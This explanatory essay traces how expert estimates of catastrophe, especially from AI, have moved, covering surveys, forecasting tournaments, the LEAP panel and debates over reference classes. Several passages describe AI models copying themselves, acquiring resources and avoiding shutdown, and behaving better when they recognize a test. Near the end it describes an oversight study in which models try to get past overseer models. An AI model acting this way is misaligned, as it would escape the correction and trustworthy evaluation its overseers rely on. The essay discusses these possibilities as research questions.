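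After a soldier died of swine flu at an army base in New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. The programme's scientists reportedly knew this and went ahead, much as the Asilomar participants had heard the reassuring data on K12 without absorbing it. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare neurological disease, and the epidemic never came. Still, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was clearly wrong, because six volunteers were a small sample and the virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919.

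### Did precautions make the difference?

A feared disaster may fail to happen because the danger was never real or because people prevented it. These explanations are easiest to tell apart after the precautions end. K12 has caused no epidemic since the NIH exempted most work with it, so containment cannot be the main reason it proved safe. The rules on the deadliest toxin genes have stayed in force, and they may be a large part of why that work has been safe. Nobody took any precaution against ignition or strangelets beyond the analysis itself.

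Grace thinks the dangers discussed at Asilomar were "close to non-existent" and asks what the precautions would have achieved if the dangers had been real. She imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and procedures that halve the chance of escape. If the organism gives people a stomach ache, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches, but if it destroys civilization, they only delay the end by about a month. The conference did improve laboratory safety in general, because many of the scientists rushing into the field had never learned to handle microbes.

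A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm afterwards. Chlorine from CFCs was already destroying ozone when governments limited the chemicals, so the precautions clearly mattered, yet Palladium mentions the replacement of CFCs in an account of failed prophecies of doom.

It may be impossible to tell what drove the revisions for nuclear war. Beard and Bronson argue that treaties, campaigns and contacts between scientists made the world safer. President Kennedy predicted that there might be 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s. Only ten have ever developed the weapons, although as many as 56 may have had the capability to start a programme. That fits their argument, but Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb. Beard and Bronson also cite an estimate that the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 was 61%, or about 1.4% a year. If that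 is roughly right, the world has also been lucky. Whatever kept the peace lowered the total risk of a nuclear winter, but not the estimated risk of one if a nuclear war happened.

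## How estimates of AI catastrophe have moved

Experts in the earlier cases rarely put a probability on disaster, but researchers have collected such estimates for artificial intelligence since 2008, years before anyone had built the systems being judged. Most of these estimates concern AI systems that become more capable than people and pursue goals nobody intended, though some also cover people who use AI to do harm.

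The estimates mostly can't be read as a trend over time, because each team asked different people about a different event. One team counted a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, while others counted only events that killed at least a tenth of humanity.

### Surveys from 2008 to 2023

In July 2008, attendees of a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers.

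| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic (the biggest) | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident (the biggest) | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people answered. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% for both AI and nanotechnology weapons, and those weapons depended on molecular machines that nobody has built since. This group was therefore willing to give a figure of 5% on very little evidence. AI is the only danger in the table with the same figure for a billion deaths and for extinction, perhaps because participants thought an AI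 able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of AI specialists in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of about 550 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that machines had reached human-level intelligence and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst, an *existential catastrophe*. The philosopher Toby Ord defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and, for example, a permanent loss of control to machines.

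Later surveys of AI researchers mostly found medians of 5%. The difference from Müller and Bostrom's 18% may not reflect a change in opinion, because their figure was a mean, and a few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. For example, Aird's (2020) database of such estimates shows that in July 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1% and a mean of 8%.

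Katja Grace, who also wrote the case study of Asilomar, has led the longest series of surveys. She and her colleagues write to everyone they can reach who has published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys, gives the medians in its *FAQ*.

| Year | Replies | Response rate | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
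|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 5%, or 10% if through loss of control |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5%, or 10% if through loss of control; 5% within 100 years |

Only one of these questions includes a deadline. None is about extinction alone, and AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how January 2024 headlines turned the result into a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity".

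The 10% figures are a reason to be cautious about the others. Loss of control is one way AI could disempower humanity, so disempowerment by that route can't be more likely than disempowerment by AI in general. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave the higher median. Different people answered each version, and answers cluster at round numbers, so a modest shift in the answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. Naming a specific route to disaster may also have made it easier to imagine.

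Most of the people Grace contacted did not reply, and critics suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts responds that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5%. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but if people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same estimate as everyone else, the estimate probably doesn't reflect much analysis.

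A larger survey, with more than 4,000 replies but a response rate of only 4%, asked researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but AI Impacts had not released the results when it published the FAQ.

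### The tournament of 2022

To get more careful estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialized in AI. Participants explained their reasoning in writing, argued in teams and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. In these forecasts, "catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

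| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

By 2100 the experts' figure is almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Dividing extinction by catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought it that a catastrophe would go all the way. The result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, which is surprisingly close. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. (For nuclear war, the superforecasters' own figures give about 2%.)

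The AI experts expected powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did, but this did not fully explain their disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters raised their probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

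Because forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward accuracy, the institute paid participants on long-range questions for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They are a small community that discusses forecasts constantly, so this is better evidence that they knew their colleagues than that they understood AI.

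The experts were not a typical sample either. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who found the exercise far-fetched also had little reason to stay, and readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

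Wording had its largest effect in a companion survey of the public. One group gave percentages, and another, after seeing examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave answers in the form "1 in X". The second group's probabilities of extinction were lower by a factor of almost a million. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own surveys, because someone who means 0.0001% would naturally round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is reasonable for people who have a small number in mind, but not for people who have no number in mind and take a hint from the format. Nobody has shown how many AI researchers do this.

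### Four months of argument, then eight weeks more

The tournament's organizers had hoped that people with opposing views would persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite prizes for good arguments. They suggest that participants mostly looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since a wrong forecast for 2100 would not embarrass them soon. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short, and overestimated how worried others were. The first pattern could also arise without such bias, because two people can expect the same AI progress over the next three years and sincerely disagree about what a far more capable system would do.

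Some participants blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads, where a reply could take more than a week. One said he had forgotten the question by then. The institute tried again with 22 people in April and May 2023, this time using reading lists and video calls. Half were "concerned" experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. The other half were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31.

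In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to anything they had heard in the project, although each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

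The groups also searched for *cruxes*, questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics put the chance of this at about 1%, and said that it would raise their credence in catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If $x$ is their credence should it not happen, the two cases must average out to what they believe now:

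$$0.01\times1\%+0.99\times x=0.1\%$$

This makes $x$ about 0.09%. The skeptics would multiply their estimate by ten if METR found such a model, but they thought their estimate would almost certainly not change. On average, the participants expected this kind of evidence to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

The two groups agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including very large falls in population or well-being, and the skeptics gave 30%. They differed mainly on speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

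The two groups' underlying disagreement was about the right reference class. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. A reader of the institute's summary argued that a long theoretical argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs such an argument, while a skeptic can point to the past. Both points are right, but neither shows which reference class fits AI.

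### Who had underestimated AI progress

Events have since settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved. Three of the questions concerned standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts).

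| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected in 2022. Multiplying the probabilities favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this treats the results as independent, so their true advantage is much smaller.

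The tournament showed that the experts had the better view of AI's speed, but it left open whether fast AI is likely to kill people. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on green technology, for example, because they expected the price of hydrogen from renewable electricity to fall much further than it did. Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

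### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel, known as LEAP, about AI at regular intervals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results from the panel's 339 experts. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how panelists' predictions changed between the summer of 2025 and April and May 2026. Both times, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. In the second survey, the superforecasters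 expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, with a median of 2047 against 2050 if it arrives this century. Forecasters who had barely changed their views in response to arguments did revise them after nine months of news, though three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

These answers concerned AI's importance, which could be for good or ill. In May and June 2026 the panel answered questions about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities that AI will cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Each probability is conditional on how far AI has advanced by 2030. In the "slow" case, AI is still a capable assistant, and in the "rapid" case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

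| Catastrophe by | LEAP, slow progress | LEAP, rapid progress | AI experts in the 2022 tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 12% |

The threshold is the same as in 2022, but the experts are different people. The LEAP median for 2100, assuming rapid progress, is slightly below the unconditional figure that the tournament's AI experts gave. This comparison therefore shows no sign that four years of unexpectedly fast progress made experts in general more afraid of mass death, though the tournament's experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. To tell whether experts changed their minds, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question repeatedly.

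Probability estimates for lesser harms are much higher. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years if present trends continue.

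According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and the financial test requires no deaths at all. These thresholds help explain why the estimate sounds far more alarming than LEAP's figures for 2030. Neither panel gave a new figure for extinction.

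### People who changed their own numbers

Individuals have also published estimates, which are often less precise than they appear. Aird records that in one 2014 interview the researcher Stuart Armstrong put the chance of humanity not surviving AI at 50%, 40% and 33%, and explained that the number "fluctuates a lot". Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, estimated in 2019 that failure to do so reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. He added, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

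Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made one of the few revisions with a clear reason. He had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems working against humans at about 5%. By Aird's reading, Shah raised this to about 9% in 2020 because he had become more pessimistic about scenarios in which AI improves in a sudden jump. Shah had described the 5% as his view before taking other people's opinions into account. Estimates of AI risk are rarely independent, and Aird warns that many people in his database had seen one another's figures.

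In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% over the next century, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. He meant only to give the right order of magnitude. James Fodor replied with an estimate of 0.05% for one route to disaster. Hadshar's article lists Fodor's figure as 0.0005%, a hundred times lower, apparently because somebody wrote the fraction 0.0005 with a percent sign. When Ord reviewed his book's estimates in 2024, he described some changes that raised the risk from AI and others that lowered it. He thought systems trained on human writing were a more promising start than the game-playing agents he had worried about earlier, but companies were now racing one another.

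The best-known revisions came in 2023 and were about timing. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that May, he said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. In July Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with him, told the US Senate that human-level AI might be only years or a few decades away, whereas researchers had previously thought it would take decades or centuries. Hinton's estimate of the danger had barely changed by December 2024, although newspapers reported that month that he had raised it. When a BBC interviewer asked whether he still saw a one-in-ten chance of disaster, he said his view had not really changed and put the chance at 10 to 20%.

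### What moved the estimates

Faster progress has the best-documented effect. It changed Hinton's and Bengio's expectations and led LEAP panelists to see AI as more important. The LEAP experts also judged catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely if progress is rapid. Panelists on both sides explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The effect is clearest in judgments about when AI will matter and how much, but median estimates of catastrophe have not risen to match.

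In 2023, skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. If they judged themselves correctly, misbehaviour in tests should matter most to them. The concerned group cared more about whether research on controlling AI was succeeding. A good safety result might therefore lower only the highest estimates, while a frightening test might raise only the lowest. The concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% is the clearest downward revision recorded here, but no safety result explains it.

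Estimates of AI catastrophe have changed more with the wording of the question than with any event. Changing a question's format shifted the public's answers almost a millionfold, while nine months of AI news shifted experts' answers by a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. LEAP's first report also misdescribed one of its questions. It presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panelists would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute behind LEAP corrected the text after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

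Some researchers think the step from capable AI to catastrophe deserves more attention than the final probability estimate. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote LEAP's first report, and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a separate species. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organizations change slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They also think society's resilience is the most neglected defence.

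Kapoor and colleagues give no probability of catastrophe, but they identify evidence that bears on their view. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but when the team had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

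## What the record implies for estimates of AI catastrophe

Experts worried less about atmospheric ignition, recombinant DNA and grey goo the longer they studied them. A 10% estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe may well fall too, but that alone is no reason to lower it now.

A coherent estimate equals the average of the values it might take later, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a researcher at 10% thinks there is a nine in ten chance that a decade of study will bring her down to 3%. In the remaining case she must end up at 73%, because

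$$0.9\times3\%+0.1\times73\%=10\%$$

She can expect to be reassured and still keep her estimate at 10% if she can imagine a finding that would raise it to 73%. If she can't imagine one, 10% is too high and she should lower it now.

If perfectly calibrated experts give each of 100 dangers a 2% chance of being real, about 98 of those estimates will eventually drop to zero. A historian who picked five of these cases at random would have about a 90% chance of finding only false alarms, and would be wrong to conclude from them that the experts were alarmist.

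### What three safe endings can show

Three of the main questions have been resolved without catastrophe: ignition of the atmosphere, epidemics from K12, and disaster from colliders at energies up to those of the LHC. The table gives the chance of three safe outcomes if the cases were independent and each fear was equally likely to be justified.

| Chance that each fear is justified | Three safe endings | Five safe endings |
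|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 90% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% |

Three safe endings are 7.5 times as likely if 2% of such fears are justified as if 50% are, so the record is evidence against the 50% rate. It barely distinguishes 2% from 10%, since it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. It would take about 35 safe endings in a row to favour 2% over 10% by 20 to 1. A reader who began by finding all three rates equally plausible would lower their average estimate from 21% to about 9%. That revision applies to AI only if AI belongs in the same class as the other three cases.

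The last column shows the effect of adding grey goo and nuclear winter to the record. The evidence against the 50% rate would grow from 7.5:1 to about 29:1. This increase would be spurious, because there has been no free-living replicator or nuclear war that could have led to either catastrophe.

### Selection effects

The evidence against the 50% rate is somewhere between about 2 to 1 and 7.5 to 1. The lower figure counts only K12 and leaves out the other two safe endings, because they concern dangers that would have killed everyone. If the air had ignited in 1945, nobody would be alive to record it. Leaving both cases out understates the evidence, though, because a danger can be real without killing anyone. Physicists might have calculated that ignition was possible and given up the bomb, and later generations could have read about their decision. The physicists found no such danger, which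 is some evidence that these fears are not usually justified.

People also forget most alarms and turn a few into legends. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals expected industrial civilization to end when the coal ran out, and hardly anyone now counts this among the false alarms. People forget reassurances too. In *Don’t Worry*, Anders Sandberg recalls an article from two years before the Manhattan Project began that told readers they need not fear a self-sustaining fission reaction. He thinks it honestly described what scientists knew at the time.

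Anyone who lists cases today already knows how they ended. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) contains two such lists. The book, co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work did much to start the current worry about superhuman AI, cites dangers that people ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The reviewer responds with Malthus's predictions about population, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The Y2K example is open to argument, since programmers spent years repairing software before 2000. In a comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critic of Yudkowsky's forecasts concedes that how the examples were found affects how much they should change readers' views.

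Arguments go through a similar filter, because people who find a frightening argument have a motive to refine it and pass it on, while those who think it weak tend to move on to other things. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gives this as one reason to distrust estimates as high as 80% by 2070, but still considers the danger important. Companies that sell AI can also pay to spread reassuring arguments, which creates a filter in the other direction.

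### Choosing a reference class

AI can be compared with past disasters as well as past alarms, and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt preferred to use disasters. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, which puts the chance of such an event at about 2% a year. Events that kill at least 10% are about a tenth as common, so the chance of one in the next 25 years is about 5%.

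The 11 events were all wars, famines or epidemics. None of the countless technologies people have introduced has directly caused a disaster of that size, so Steinhardt does not treat novelty as a reason for alarm. He looks instead at what the past disasters had in common. Some, such as droughts, were large from the start. Others grew because they copied themselves, as germs do, or because groups of people coordinated to seize land and power. AI software can copy itself, adapts quickly to new data and might learn to coordinate in far larger groups than people can. He therefore adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% from history. The 10 points are his own judgment and are not derived from the count of past disasters.

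His figures are also little help in estimating the risk of extinction. In his data, a disaster ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. If that pattern held all the way to extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 2% per century. Toby Ord has argued from the fossil record that the extinction risk from natural causes cannot be above 0.1% per century, because otherwise humans and similar species would not have lasted so long. The pattern must therefore stop holding somewhere between the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone.

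| Reference class | What happened | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fears about world-ending technology | None of three came true | Anything from almost no risk to well over 10% |
| New technologies of every kind | None directly killed 1% of humanity within a decade | Very little risk |
| Events that killed 10% of humanity | About one every 500 years | 5% in 25 years, for all causes together |
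| Humans spreading to new continents | About a third of mammals died out, including nearly all the large ones | High risk, if AI resembles a rival species |

The last row covers the period from 50,000 to 10,000 years ago, when Steinhardt would have expected only about 4% of mammals to disappear. He follows a review that attributes much of the loss to humans, with a changing climate also contributing. The comparison with AI is alarming but loose. The extinctions took thousands of years, and people design, test and sell AI systems, whereas the mammals had no such role in producing humans.

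No formula determines which row is right for AI, but a forecaster can ask which feature of a class produced its outcome and whether AI shares that feature. The mammals of Australia and the Americas died out because they met a capable hunter and had no time to adapt to it. The more confident a forecaster is that people will have time to adapt to AI, the less weight that row should get.

### The case for discounting

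Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium makes the fullest case for treating alarms about AI as one more in a long series. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that aircraft would wipe out European civilization in the next war. Later writers predicted mass starvation from overpopulation in the 1970s, and the exhaustion of metals and fuels. Landau-Taylor says that each time, people went from claiming that a disaster was possible in principle to claiming that it was coming soon, and the public lost interest after waiting twenty or thirty years.

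Landau-Taylor is right that many of these predictions failed, but a count of false alarms can hide real catastrophes. Baldwin was right to fear the next war, even though it did not end European civilization as he predicted. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people and around 3% of the world's, which makes it a catastrophe by Steinhardt's definition. Landau-Taylor thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, so he offers the pattern of failed predictions as a fair reason to demand a complete argument.

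The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) examines particular estimates step by step in *Exaggerating the risks*, a long series of essays that covers climate change, biological threats and a report by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. In the essay on Ord's *The Precipice*, he asks what supports Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. The support he finds is laboratory accidents, the Soviet weapons programme and the falling cost of biotechnology. Sceptics accept these facts too, and he finds no argument that leads from them to 1 in 30. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists, yet an expert he cites doubts that it ever produced a weapon that could have changed the outcome of a battle.

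Thorstad also complains that people who write about the distant future take care to imagine enormous numbers but seldom consider equally tiny probabilities. The chance of a given catastrophe might be one in 100, or one in ten billion. People who know nothing about it tend to pick a number such as 1% or 5%, which looks modest but may be far too high.

One reader replied that nobody could have data on the amateur biology of 2085, so a lack of evidence today is what we would see whether or not it will be dangerous. The same is true of AI systems that nobody has built. There is a further limit to Thorstad's method. Showing that an estimate has no support does not show that it is too high, because 1 in 30 million would need support as well. He would answer that the burden falls on whoever makes the extraordinary claim. That is reasonable for a claim that needs many unlikely steps, but people disagree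 about whether AI catastrophe is such a claim. (In a separate series, Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that writers also inflate the value of reducing these risks. That bears on how much to spend, and leaves the probabilities as they were.)

In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that existential risks from AI are "necessarily somewhat speculative", because by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late. But governments have to choose which dangers to prepare for, and they do little to prepare for an alien invasion. The comparison is a little unfair, since companies are trying to build the kind of AI that might pose the risk.

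### The case against discounting

Physicists could put a limit on the risk of ignition by assuming the worst wherever they lacked data. This method doesn't work for AI because the unknowns include a future system's goals and abilities, and assuming the worst about those gives a useless limit of 100%.

AI may remain near the top of people's lists of dangers partly because it is so hard to analyse. Estimates of a danger tend to fall when scientists can study it, which leaves people more worried about the dangers scientists can't study. A sceptic may fairly suspect that better understanding would lower the estimates for AI too. But that understanding doesn't exist yet, and until it does, estimates have to include the chance that it will confirm the danger.

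Argument error matters a great deal when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but it hardly affects estimates like those for AI. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It can also lower very high estimates. Suppose someone's argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then about 64%. People with extreme estimates in either direction therefore have the most reason to move towards the middle.

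AI also differs from the earlier dangers because it can respond to being studied. Nitrogen nuclei collide in the same way whether or not a physicist is measuring them. A sufficiently capable AI system might recognize a test and behave better during it, so a series of good results would be weaker evidence of safety than a similar series from an accelerator. However, engineers and institutions also adapt, and they can correct faults they find in early systems. This is more reassuring if the faults appear gradually.

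At Los Alamos, Bethe and Konopinski understood the physics of ignition better than almost anyone and worried least, whereas some of the leading builders of AI are worried. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of disaster at 10 to 20%, although other experts, such as Yann LeCun, consider it negligible. The builders' worry is a difference from 1945, but it is not independent evidence. Landau-Taylor points out that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire several of these builders to found their companies. People who took the danger seriously were more likely to go on to run AI laboratories, so their concern is weaker evidence than it would be if they had started out as sceptics.

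Safe experience with weaker AI systems may not carry over to stronger ones, just as the Mike test was a poor guide to the fallout from Castle Bravo. Millions of people use AI systems without disaster, which is good evidence about those systems under human supervision but weak evidence about systems that can do much more with less supervision. Still, if dangerous behaviour grows with ability, less capable systems should show milder forms of it first, and each generation that doesn't should reassure us somewhat about the next.

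In *Big bang, low bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely disregard it. Price was answering critics, including the editors of *Nature*, who wanted less talk of a future AI doomsday and more of present harms. His principle doesn't raise anyone's estimate, but by its standard a reader persuaded by Thorstad to lower an estimate from 10% to 1% still has a good deal to worry about.

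### Yudkowsky on LA-602 and RHIC

In "LA-602 vs. RHIC Review", a blog post of 19 June 2008, Yudkowsky compared two of the earlier cases, the secret study of atmospheric ignition and the Brookhaven panel's public report on its collider. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, summarizes the post as saying that the study is a genuine discussion of the risks and the report is a work of public relations. akkartik (2008) paraphrased Yudkowsky's wider claim that scientists could no longer analyse such dangers seriously, because merely asking the question threatened the funding of their whole field. In this paraphrase, an honest assessment would require a classified project and a report written only for scientists, which the public would not see for fifty years.

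Konopinski and his colleagues pointed out the weakest part of their own analysis and ended by asking for further work, while Brookhaven Lab announced that there were "no credible mechanisms for catastrophic scenarios at RHIC" and no reason to delay. But it was also easier to be candid in 1946, because the Trinity test was over and could no longer be cancelled.

Judging by the same cases, secrecy is a poor remedy. Bridgman could not check the bomb physicists' reasoning, whereas Kent could get Brookhaven's report corrected because it was public and he had no stake in the collider.

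The claim about funding does not fit AI well. In 2023 many leaders of the field signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and investors kept funding AI companies. A company loses little by admitting that AI in general is dangerous, but it would lose far more by finding that its next product is too dangerous to sell. Yudkowsky's suspicion therefore applies better to safety reports on particular systems.

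### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, who helped correct the collider argument in 2005, proposed in 2025 that AI companies should calculate their risk before going further. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which Tegmark co-wrote, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) define the *Compton constant* as the probability that a powerful AI system will escape human control. They have in mind *artificial superintelligence*, a hypothetical system more capable than people at everything. They want the kind of number that regulators already require in other industries, such as a less than 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core.

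The Compton constant is named after the story that Compton calculated the odds of an atomic bomb igniting the air. His three in a million was only a threshold for stopping, so there was never a Compton constant for the bomb. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as three in 100,000. News Sniffer's copy of a Guardian report on the proposal, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives it as one in three million.

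As a first step toward estimating how often oversight of AI would succeed, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one model tries to get past another acting as its overseer. They measured how each side's skill grows with general ability, then calculated how often a chain of overseers, each watching a somewhat stronger model, would succeed. For the same gap in ability, success ranged from about 9% in one game to 52% in debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

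The results are useful for comparing methods of oversight, since the overseer does better as ability grows in some games but not in others. They are very poor estimates of the chance of losing control, because the games are simple, the models misbehaved only because the team told them to, and the calculation treats each step as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest that more realistic tests could produce a usable figure.

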